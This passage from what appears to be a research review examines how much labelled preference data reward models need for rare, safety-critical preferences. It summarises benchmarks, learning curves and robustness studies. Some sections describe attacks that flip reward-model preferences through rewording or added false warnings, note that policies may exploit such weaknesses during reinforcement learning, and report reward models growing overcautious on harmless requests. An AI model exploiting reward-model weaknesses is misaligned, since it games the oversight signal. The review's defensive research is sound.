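Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the relationship is roughly linear among the highest scores.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

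When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst misuse query, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution. They extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt their requests and users who find new uses for a model both break this assumption. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

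Something similar might work for reward models, with the score difference between the safe and the dangerous response in place of p. The ten smallest differences could then indicate how often the dangerous response would score higher in a larger sample. But if a reward model scores dangerous responses well above safe ones on a subject the test doesn't cover, the differences on other subjects may not reveal it.

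### How large current tests are

The main benchmarks would have enough safety cases to support a 1% bound on a model's average safety error if the labels were perfect and the model made no mistakes.

| Benchmark | Safety cases | Bound if a model makes no errors | Labels flagged by Land and Bikel |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 583 in the audit | 0.5% | 15 of 583 |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 | 0.7% | 24 of 337 audited |
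| RM-Bench | About 3,200 versions of roughly 400 cases | 0.7% | 125 of about 3,200 |

The RM-Bench row is partly an estimate. RM-Bench presents the same answers in several styles, so Land and Bikel's copy has more than 10,000 items, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,327 separate cases in the whole benchmark. Treating the safety items as independent would suggest a bound of 0.1%.

The flagged labels are a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. On *RewardBench 2*, a model that disagreed with every flagged safety label and got everything else right would score about 93%, yet the best reward models score nearly 97%. Either many of the flagged labels are correct, or these models share some of the benchmark's mistakes. A score of 96.7% means 15 disagreements with the labels in 450 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate from 2.0% to 5.4%.

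Many of the older benchmark's cases are also easy. All the general language models in Land and Bikel's audit gave the same answer on nearly a third of the RewardBench safety items. Those items narrow the error bars but provide little information about difficult cases.

Claims about specific dangers need far more data than any of these benchmarks contains. Bounding the error rate on advice about drug interactions at 0.1% would take 3,000 independent cases on that subject with no mistakes. That is more than six times as many cases as *RewardBench 2* has for all of safety.

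## Accuracy on minority and safety preferences as labels increase

A test on enough critical pairs measures a reward model's accuracy at one dataset size. To find out whether a data-efficiency gain extends to critical preferences, researchers have to repeat the test as they add labels. Few published learning curves cover safety preferences alone, though Shen and colleagues' steep curve for SafeRLHF does. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence, but its main experiments divide preferences in other ways and only an appendix covers safety.

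### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues took their labels from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs without paid annotators. They trained reward models built on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

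They then split held-out forum pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Where the longer answer had won, accuracy reached 82% almost immediately and stayed at about that level. Where the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. Longer answers won more often overall, so the models learned that pattern first and spent most of their training learning the exceptions.

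Suppose 60% of the pairs favour the longer answer. Early accuracy is then 72% on average, and a gain of 10 points on the other 40% of pairs raises the average by only four. Nearly all the later improvement comes from this minority, so a developer who stops once the average seems good enough mostly misses out on accuracy gains there. Minority preferences aren't necessarily critical, but some could be, since the alternative to a short refusal or an honest admission of ignorance is often a longer answer that seems thorough.

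On test sets from other sources, the trend depended on the kind of preference. The table shows how the loss changed as the number of forum pairs grew.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (flawed answers that look good) | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Objective (answers that can be checked) | No improvement on any of six tests | Fell slightly on two, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six |
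| Subjective (opinions of people or GPT-4) | Did not fall | Did not fall | Did not fall |
| Safety section of RewardBench | Fell | Fell, then levelled off | Fell, then levelled off |
| Harmlessness section of RMB | Fell | Levelled off | Rose |

The adversarial results are encouraging for high-stakes preferences, because those tests include answers with inserted factual errors. But the objective results suggest that more labels of this kind may not help a reward model catch an expensive programming mistake until the base model is large enough.

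Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective results reflect a conflict over style. Their models favoured long answers less as training went on, while some of the people and models that supplied the test labels still favoured them. After correction for length and formatting, the largest model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training pairs still didn't raise scores, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

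The training loss of the largest model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, and the gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues believe the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. Nobody has shown that the same thing would happen in a second run.

### More forum labels, more caution

The harmlessness section of the RMB benchmark covers both dangerous requests and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. On RM-Bench, which separates the two, the loss on dangerous requests fell and then levelled off, while the loss on harmless ones rose late in training. More forum labels therefore seem to have made the models too cautious without making them worse at recognising real danger. Wang and colleagues suggest that a question about weapons in a game, for example, could yield information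 that also applies to real weapons.

These curves vary the number of forum votes, so they show how labels about ordinary questions affect safety accuracy. They don't show how many safety labels a model needs. SafeRLHF's curve is better evidence for that.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three ordinary preference datasets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback with 100,000, and an RLHFlow collection with 800,000. For each dataset, they started once from the plain Qwen model and once from the model already trained on forum votes. The table shows how much the forum training changed accuracy, in percentage points, corrected for style and averaged over the tests of each kind.

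| Model and fine-tuning pairs | Subjective | Objective | Adversarial | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 7,000 pairs | +1.4 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +2.1 |
| 7 billion, 100,000 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| 7 billion, 800,000 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| 72 billion, 7,000 | +1.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| 72 billion, 100,000 | +0.8 | +3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 72 billion, 800,000 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

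Forum training helped most when there were few fine-tuning labels, and for the larger model it improved objective accuracy far more than safety. Accuracy on three of the four safety tests was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. RMB's harmlessness section had more room, with accuracies between 60% and 73%, but forum training changed them by only −1.1 to +1.3 points. Two training runs with different random seeds can easily differ by that much.

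The size of a data-efficiency gain can therefore depend on the test. On OffsetBias, one of the adversarial tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.6% with forum training and 7,000 pairs. Without forum training, it scored 83.4% with 800,000 pairs. The gain is more than 100-fold if the forum votes don't count as labels. There is no comparable gain on harmlessness, because the model without forum training already did better with the 7,000 pairs than with the 800,000.

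### Three datasets are not a learning curve

That last result looks alarming when helpfulness and harmlessness are side by side. These are the RMB accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter model without forum training:

| Fine-tuning data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness without the style correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 74.3% | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 78.4% | 69.7% | 69.2% |
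| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 78.7% | 62.9% | 66.8% |

Harmlessness seems to fall by almost 10 points as the number of labels grows, but the three datasets also differ in content, and any of these differences could explain the fall. For example, trained annotators rated the HelpSteer2 responses, while language models produced the UltraFeedback rankings. A learning curve would require samples of different sizes from the same dataset. Without the style correction, the fall shrinks to 1.6 points.

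Results from the Skywork project suggest otherwise. Liu and colleagues report RMB scores on tasks where the reward model must pick the best of several responses. An older Skywork model, with 27 billion parameters and about 80,000 training pairs, scored 63.1 on helpfulness and 59.9 on harmlessness. A newer one, with 8 billion parameters and 26 million pairs, scored 76.5 and 75.8, so harmlessness improved slightly more than helpfulness. The base models and label quality also changed, and this comparison isn't a learning curve either, but it does show that training on a very large general dataset needn't reduce accuracy on harmlessness.

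Some developers collect separate labels for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The first was trained on 66,000 preference pairs. The second was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe rather than compared with each other. Safety may have needed fewer labels than the developers used.

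### Why groups have different curves

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fitted a separate power law with an offset to each group's error, counting only the training examples from that group. They trace differences in error between groups to variance, bias and noise. Variance is error from having limited training data, and more data reduces it. Bias appears when a type of model suits one group better than another, and more data doesn't remove it if the model can't represent the right answer. Noise is what no model could predict from the available information, so more data doesn't remove it either.

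In their income experiment, a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. The gap was 6 percentage points with all the data, and extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives about 4. The opposite error, predicting a high income for someone with a low one, was more common for men. That gap was 7.8 points with all the data and is about 8 when extrapolated to unlimited data, so collecting more of the same data would not reduce it.

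Preference labels can have the same problem. Whether it is safe to double a missed dose may depend on a kidney condition that the user hasn't mentioned. Labellers will disagree or guess, and a reward model will keep making errors when comparing answers to such questions, however many labels it gets. Better information about the user would help, as would a preference for answers that ask for it.

A small group doesn't always have the highest error. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will get the rarest preferences wrong most often.

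### When a group needs its own labels

Labels from one group often help another. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rose for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's data. Wang and colleagues found something similar across subjects. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on pairs from the whole network. They also gave extra weight to rare programming topics, which hardly changed the scores. But those tests cover general requests, so accuracy on the rare topics could have improved undetected.

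Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, suggest that the distance between the base model's representations of different groups predicts whether a group needs its own labels. In a simple demonstration, they trained a network to tell whether red and green handwritten digits were odd or even. The network represented both colours in almost the same way, so it could learn from red digits alone and still do well on green ones. It represented digits above and below five differently, and accuracy on either range fell sharply when they removed that range from the fine-tuning data.

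They also prove a limit for classifiers trained on a fixed representation. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of representations, among cases with the same correct answer. If two classifiers use training data with different shares of each group, then

$$|\text{Acc}_1(g)-\text{Acc}_2(g)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_1-\text{Acc}_2|$$

where Acc(g) is accuracy on group g and Acc is overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and the two overall accuracies differ by half a point, changing the mix of labels can't change a group's accuracy by more than 4.5 points.

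Alloula and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying each group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. The distance between the model's representations of the groups predicted how much a group's accuracy depended on its own labels, but the group's share of the earlier training data and the model's initial accuracy on the group did not. When they trained a model to represent the groups more similarly, the dependence shrank. But the effects were often small, and all the tasks were yes-or-no classifications. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for reward models.

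If it does, a developer could use it before buying many labels about a rare danger, but would still need a few to start. Suppose a base model represents a safe dose and a fatal one identically. Its representations of answers about doses, taken as a whole, might then match those of ordinary answers, with the same mix of apparently good and bad ones. The problem would appear only when comparing good dose answers with good ordinary answers, and bad with bad, which requires labels. Estimates of the distance are also noisy and tend to be too high when a group has few examples, as is normal for rare preferences.

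Once a developer knows that a group needs its own labels, a formula from Rolf and colleagues gives the share of the training data it should have. If γ is the group's share of real cases, σ² measures how much error its own labels can remove, and p is the exponent of its learning curve, the share that minimises average error is proportional to

$$(\gamma\sigma^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

With p at 0.5 and groups that are equally hard to learn, a group that makes up 2% of cases should get about 7% of the labels. The formula weights all errors equally. If an error on the rare group does 100 times as much harm, multiplying that group's γ by 100 gives the share of labels that minimises expected harm, about 62%. The best dataset for high-stakes preferences may therefore have a very different mix of cases from ordinary use.

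Giving existing labels more weight costs less than collecting new ones, but it can't teach a model about a drug that none of the labels cover. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting can help when a group has very few labels. However, it made predictions worse in one experiment and generally helped less than collecting a better mix of data.

### Situations that appear only once

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a single label about a rare situation can be important. As in Novikov's model, the data consist of many subpopulations, most of them rare, and a learner often can't handle a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains one about a particular drug interaction. Memorising its label is useful if the interaction accounts for one case in 10,000, but nearly useless if it accounts for one in 10 million.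 The learner can't tell which is true from a single example, so if it ignores all such examples, it loses the useful ones too.

Feldman calculates how not fitting rare examples affects error, using 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15% in a case with ten classes.

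*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test this theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments on images and language as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine what it has memorised about rare examples to handle new cases.

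Low-data methods may have trouble with such situations. The rules that Xie and colleagues derived from 70 pairs are general by design, so they can't store thousands of separate exceptions. Removing labels that an earlier model ranked incorrectly, as the first Skywork project did with its adversarial pairs, can discard unusual cases along with mistakes. However, a capable base model may have learned about the drug interaction in pretraining, in which case it doesn't need to memorise a label.

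Noisy labels reduce the benefit of memorising. In Feldman's model, memorising an isolated label still helps as long as that label is the one most likely to be correct. If labellers are wrong on 16% of pairs, as the agreement rate for InstructGPT implies, the benefit falls to about two thirds of what it would be with perfect labels. But according to the survey, memorising can hurt accuracy when there is a lot of noise. For a rare safety preference, a few labels that experts have checked carefully may help more than many unchecked ones.

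### A few labels with a large effect

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *SAFER* that safety accuracy can depend on a small part of a dataset. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of 16,384 features, they identified 32 related to safety, such as one for harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

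Shi and colleagues scored each pair by how differently its two responses activated these features. They reversed the labels of the few highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. Safety accuracy dropped substantially, while chat accuracy hardly changed. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety accuracy.

Shen and colleagues found that reward models could tolerate many randomly reversed labels. Reversing the clearest safety labels does much more damage, which a test of general chat wouldn't reveal. But the experiment doesn't show how many safety labels a model needs, because a reversed label trains the model toward the wrong preference, which is worse than having no label.

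*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes using a model's internals to improve accuracy on rare preferences. The idea is that reward models develop separate circuits (groups of neurons that work together) for rare situations, and that these circuits are unreliable because they get little training. Developers would look for neurons that are more active on rare inputs, change their activity to confirm that they affect the score, and then generate training examples that activate the weakest circuits.

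The paper also offers a bound on the error for rare inputs:

$$L_{\text{rare}} \le L_{\text{common}} + C\sqrt{\frac{k\log(1/\delta)}{N_{\text{rare}}}} + \beta D$$

Here k is the number of circuits for rare inputs, N_rare is the number of rare training examples, and D measures how much those circuits differ from the ones for common inputs. C and β are constants, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a tenth as many rare examples, the middle term is 3.2 times as large. Adding more labels doesn't shrink the last term.

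Liu's proposal includes no proof of the bound and no experiments, and the evidence for specialised circuits comes from how language models process rare words. Even if reward models have such circuits, developers would need examples of rare situations to find them, so the method could make better use of known dangers but wouldn't uncover ones missing from the data.

### When the crowd agrees about safety

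Safety preferences might need fewer labels than other preferences if people agree about them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies people who have different goals but share safety rules. Two passengers might want a self-driving car to go to different places, but neither wants it to hit anyone. Labels from both would teach the car the same safety rule, even though the labels conflict about the destination.

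Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe action. If each action sequence has 100 steps and the personal part stays between −1 and 1 at each step, personal rewards can make one sequence at most 200 points better than another. If K is more than 200, everyone therefore prefers any safe sequence to any unsafe one. They prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited labels from these people will also rank every safe sequence above every unsafe one.

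Their second theorem shows that when people disagree, the reward model adopts one group's whole ranking if that group supplies a large enough share of the labels. Suppose there are 100 possible sequences, and the majority's ranking places at least 50 others between any two that people disagree about how to order. The model is then guaranteed to adopt that ranking once the majority supplies more than 66% of the labels. If any disputed pair is adjacent in the ranking, the guarantee applies only above 99%.

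Both results also held in robot simulations. When one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others, the reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it gave too much weight to what the majority wanted. Lin and Brown therefore tried a different method that first learns a range of behaviours that satisfy different people, then combines them to perform a new task. The table shows average results over six simulated environments, with equal numbers of labels from each group. Task scores are relative to a method given the true safety rule, and safety violations are relative to training on the task alone.

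| Training method | Task score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 146% | 100% |
| Task reward and a reward model trained on mixed labels | 82% | 5% |
| Lin and Brown's method, two versions | 92% to 93% | 2% to 3% |
| Task reward and a reward model trained on safety labels only | 104% | 1% |

Safety labels worked best when they were separate from people's other preferences. This supports collecting them separately, as DeepSeek did, if people can judge safety independently of everything else. But the simulated users always had the same safety rule. When Lin and Brown reversed some labels at random, safety got worse while task performance barely changed, so the usual measure of success would not have shown the damage.

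They also tried a very simple language task, with one question and three kinds of answer, each in a safe and a harmful version. One simulated user supplied 80% of the labels and a second supplied the other 20%. Lin and Brown's method gave no harmful answers, but it scored 0.75 on the task, compared with 0.95 for a model that ignored safety.

Real people agree less, though almost everyone prefers a refusal to instructions for making a bomb, so labels on such pairs should reinforce one another whoever supplies them. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed in their priorities for conversations about suicide, so more labels from one of them would mainly teach a reward model that psychiatrist's standards. A developer can check whether labelers agree by having several people label the same small set of critical pairs before paying for thousands more.

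## Tests on shifted and altered data

Most studies take a reward model's training pairs and held-out pairs from the same collection. Similar people wrote the prompts, the same language models wrote the responses, and the annotators followed the same instructions. High accuracy on the held-out pairs shows that the reward model can predict choices in that collection, but the model may be relying on a pattern that doesn't predict choices in other data.

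Suppose that in 95% of a collection's safety pairs, only the preferred response contains an apology, and in the other 5%, only the rejected response does. A reward model that scored responses only by whether they contained an apology would be right on 95% of held-out pairs, but it would also rate an apologetic answer that recommends a fatal dose above a safe answer with no apology. Only the exceptions could correct this during training, and a random sample of 20 labels has a 36% chance of containing none, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 100. Low-data methods might therefore be especially prone to such shortcuts. However, training on a few labels may also change the base model less, so the reward model could retain more of the base model's information about doses.

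Harder tests remove the clue by using pairs from another source, altering the responses without changing which is better, or collecting real failures. A bad result shows a weakness in the reward model. To show that too few labels caused the weakness, researchers would also have to repeat the test on reward models trained on different amounts of data, which they have rarely done.

### From one dataset to another

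Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models still work under distribution shift. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The datasets had between about 7,900 and 115,000 training pairs. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on pairs from all three in the same category.

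The experiment used weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from half of the training pairs, then labelled the other half. A model with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. For comparison, Le and colleagues trained the larger model on each dataset's original labels.

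The table shows how many percentage points each kind of model scored below a model trained on the test dataset's own labels, averaged over Llama and Qwen models. ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' proposed method for reducing this gap.

| Test pairs | Original labels | Weak model's labels | Weak model's labels with ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Another helpfulness dataset | 8.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
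| Another harmlessness dataset | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

When the stronger model learned from the weak model's labels, its average shortfall was 1.0 points on the same dataset and 6.4 points on the others. When it learned from the original labels, the shortfall on the other datasets was still 5.2 points, so most of the loss came from changing datasets. Weak-to-strong training still helped after the change, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The stronger model beat its weak teacher by an average of 1.2 points on the same dataset and 2.4 points on the others.

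Some of the drops in accuracy were much larger than average. A Llama model that learned from weak labels on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset's held-out pairs but 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, little better than guessing. A model trained on Anthropic's own labels scored 72.6% on the Anthropic pairs.

The small average loss on harmlessness is misleading because it averages gains with large losses. With original labels, models trained on RAIL or Anthropic's data did 3 to 7 points better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, but the models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF fell 8 to 10 points short on the other two datasets.

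A reward model's accuracy can drop on a new dataset because people there preferred different kinds of response, which isn't necessarily an error by the model. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A model that has learned to score thorough answers highly may therefore rank responses differently from people who wanted short answers. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts, response style and labelling rules all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

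They also didn't train on different numbers of pairs from the same dataset. Comparing the datasets doesn't suggest that size was decisive. RAIL is the smallest of the six, yet models trained on its original labels fell only 2 to 3 points short on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, more than three times as large, fell about 8 points short.

### Holding on to the base model's features

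Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features of the base model with features that suit only that dataset. ANCHOR (short for representation anchoring) adds a penalty for changing the model's internal states. For each response, the training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{base}}\right\rVert^2$$

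Here h_t is the final layer's state at token t of the response, and the corresponding base state comes from a frozen copy of the model. T is the number of tokens, d is the number of values in each state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A very weak penalty (λ = 0.0001) worked best. Stronger penalties generally lowered accuracy, probably because they stopped the model from learning the preferences.

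ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. It cut the extra loss from using weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the 5.2 points lost by changing datasets remained. Most of the benefit was on helpfulness, while harmlessness improved by only 0.3 points. In one case, ANCHOR lowered the score on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs from 59.4% to 56.8%, for a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3.

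The penalty should preserve whatever the base model has learned about danger, but it would probably also preserve inherited biases like those that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.

### Harder pairs and more wrong answers

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench, but part of this drop comes from the format. In most categories of the newer benchmark, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. If a model had an independent 90% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, it would pick the right answer 73% of the time.

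Safety scores held up better than most. The leading reward models mostly scored above 90% on safety, but none scored above 67% on following precise instructions. The safety cases test whether a reward model favors refusals in the right cases, such as when someone asks for a detailed guide to building a tattoo gun. A reward model could do well on this test and still fail to identify the better of two detailed medical answers.

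The benchmark's developers also trained their own reward models on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, separately and together. The table shows average scores for five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Pairs | Factuality | Safety | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 270,000 | 72.8 | 81.9 | 64.2 |
| Skywork | 80,000 | 61.9 | 88.7 | 66.6 |
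| Both | 350,000 | 74.8 | 86.3 | 70.3 |

Adding the Tulu pairs to the Skywork pairs raised the overall average by almost four points but lowered the safety score by more than two. The safety score fell for four of the five base models. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it is only about ten of the 450 safety cases, and each score comes from the best of several training runs.

These collections differ in content as well as size, but the developers also trained reward models on smaller samples of both, and those models did worse on this harder test. The overall decline doesn't show whether having fewer labels hurts performance on safety more or less than on other categories.

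### Style against substance

Many benchmarks pair a strong language model's response with a weak one's, so a reward model can succeed by detecting the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both responses in most of its pairs. In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong answer 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

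Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, a comparison is hard if the better response has the simpler style, normal if the styles match, and easy if the better response has the more elaborate style. In the original experiments, leading reward models were right on 46.6% of hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing, though the best averaged about 70% across all three difficulty levels.

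The effect on safety depends on the kind of request. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B scored much higher on hard comparisons where the correct choice was a refusal than on those where it was an answer to a harmless request. The model therefore often rated a detailed refusal above a short, helpful answer. Such errors make a model less useful but are rarely catastrophic.

The high score on refusals is weak evidence of performance on subtle dangers. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful responses, so the choice is between refusing and openly complying. The deliberately inserted factual errors, such as the one about the cat, are in the 129 general chat cases. No part of the benchmark tests for subtle errors that are dangerous, such as a one-word change that turns a safe dose into a fatal one.

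Liu, Yao and colleagues compared finished reward models and didn't vary the amount of training data. WorldPM's loss on adversarial tests fell as it was trained on more forum votes, which suggests that more data can help with this kind of weakness.

### Searching for changes that reverse a preference

*RM-Bench* uses the same altered responses for every reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead describes a search for changes that make a particular model prefer the worse response. The search finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the difference in scores, and GPT-4o rewords the text at those points without changing its meaning. These steps repeat until the reward model switches to the worse response, up to 15 times.

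A simpler attack adds a sentence of false warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better response and a sentence of endorsement to the worse one. The researchers tried up to five combinations of warning and endorsement on each pair. The table shows results on 2,312 of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. The last two columns show shares of the pairs that each model initially ranked correctly.

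| Reward model | Correct before changes | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

Beaver did worst, although its developers trained it specifically for safety. Because the percentages come from a deliberate search, they almost certainly overstate how often ordinary rewording would reverse a preference. Some reversals after the added sentences may be reasonable, because a false warning makes a good answer worse. The results are more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a language model may find the same weaknesses by trial and error.

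In the first column, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with only 61.9% of Anthropic's labels, even though it learned from 26 million pairs and scores 96.7% on the safety section of *RewardBench 2*. Le and colleagues' model, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 72.5% on almost the same pairs after training on at most 42,000 from the same source. A small, closely matched dataset was therefore more useful for predicting these annotators' choices than a much larger general one. This doesn't necessarily make Le and colleagues' model safer, because the Skywork model may be right in some of its disagreements with the annotators.

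The study didn't vary the number of training labels. But a model trained on 26 million pairs still had the weakness, so a general shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers attribute the reversals to unstable features, which help predict preferences in the training data but change greatly when the wording does. They used sparse autoencoders to separate these features from the rest of the model's internal state. A small classifier using the separated features distinguished reworded pairs that the Llama-based model got wrong from unaltered pairs 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using the raw internal state.

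They then trained a small correction to the score, leaving the reward model itself unchanged. Training on about 360 pairs with misleading added sentences restored the right preference on 81.3% of the remaining pairs of that kind. The corrected model also kept the right preference on 96.1% of the unaltered pairs it had ranked correctly before. When the added sentences used new wording, the correction still restored 68.7%. A correction trained on about 410 reworded pairs restored only 20.5%. A few hundred examples largely fixed a fault that always takes a similar form, but not one that looks different in every response.

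### Training on a reward model's own failures

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a reward model to generate examples of its own mistakes. A language model trained on the preference data supplies likely next tokens for a good response. At each step, the method favours the token that most lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term to keep the text readable. This produces responses that people should prefer but the reward model scores badly.

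To find bad responses with high scores, the search uses a language model trained on reversed labels and looks for tokens that raise the score. In one example, the reward model gave −1.2 to a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack on a financial institution, and 2.1 to a response that described how to carry one out.

The full method, REFORM, starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. It generates new versions of both responses in each pair, keeps those that the reward model scores incorrectly, adds them to the training data, and trains a new reward model from scratch. For Anthropic's data, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790.

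Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test responses by padding them with unnecessary words, or by misspelling, capitalising or repeating harmful words. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy than the originals, except with capitalisation. In one example, padding lowered the original model's score for an answer from 4.6 to −15.4, while the new model's score rose slightly, from 3.8 to 4.5. REFORM also did better on average than a method that expanded the training data eightfold by recombining existing responses, so the choice of added examples mattered more than their number.

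After the repair, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data (three pairs out of 512) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset, PKU BeaverTails (nine pairs out of 512). The targeted examples worked only when combined with the original data. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails model on the new examples alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

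This is good evidence that targeted examples can fix known kinds of failure without new human labels. It doesn't show that a shortage of labels caused the failures, because the original datasets stayed the same size. The search also starts from prompts in the training data, so it is unlikely to find mistakes about dangers absent from those prompts.

### Robots that knock things over

Altered text is only a substitute for failures that happen in use. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) studied real failures, using three reward models that score videos of robots by how well the robots follow instructions. The first was trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. The second was GPT-5, prompted to score each frame, and the third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress on a task.

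Tian and colleagues checked how often the three reward models ranked pairs of robot attempts at a task in the same order as human evaluators' scores. The models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools.

In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores. In another, a robot spilled some of the nuts it was pouring onto a plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores. The models seemed to reward visible progress towards the goal without penalizing damage along the way.

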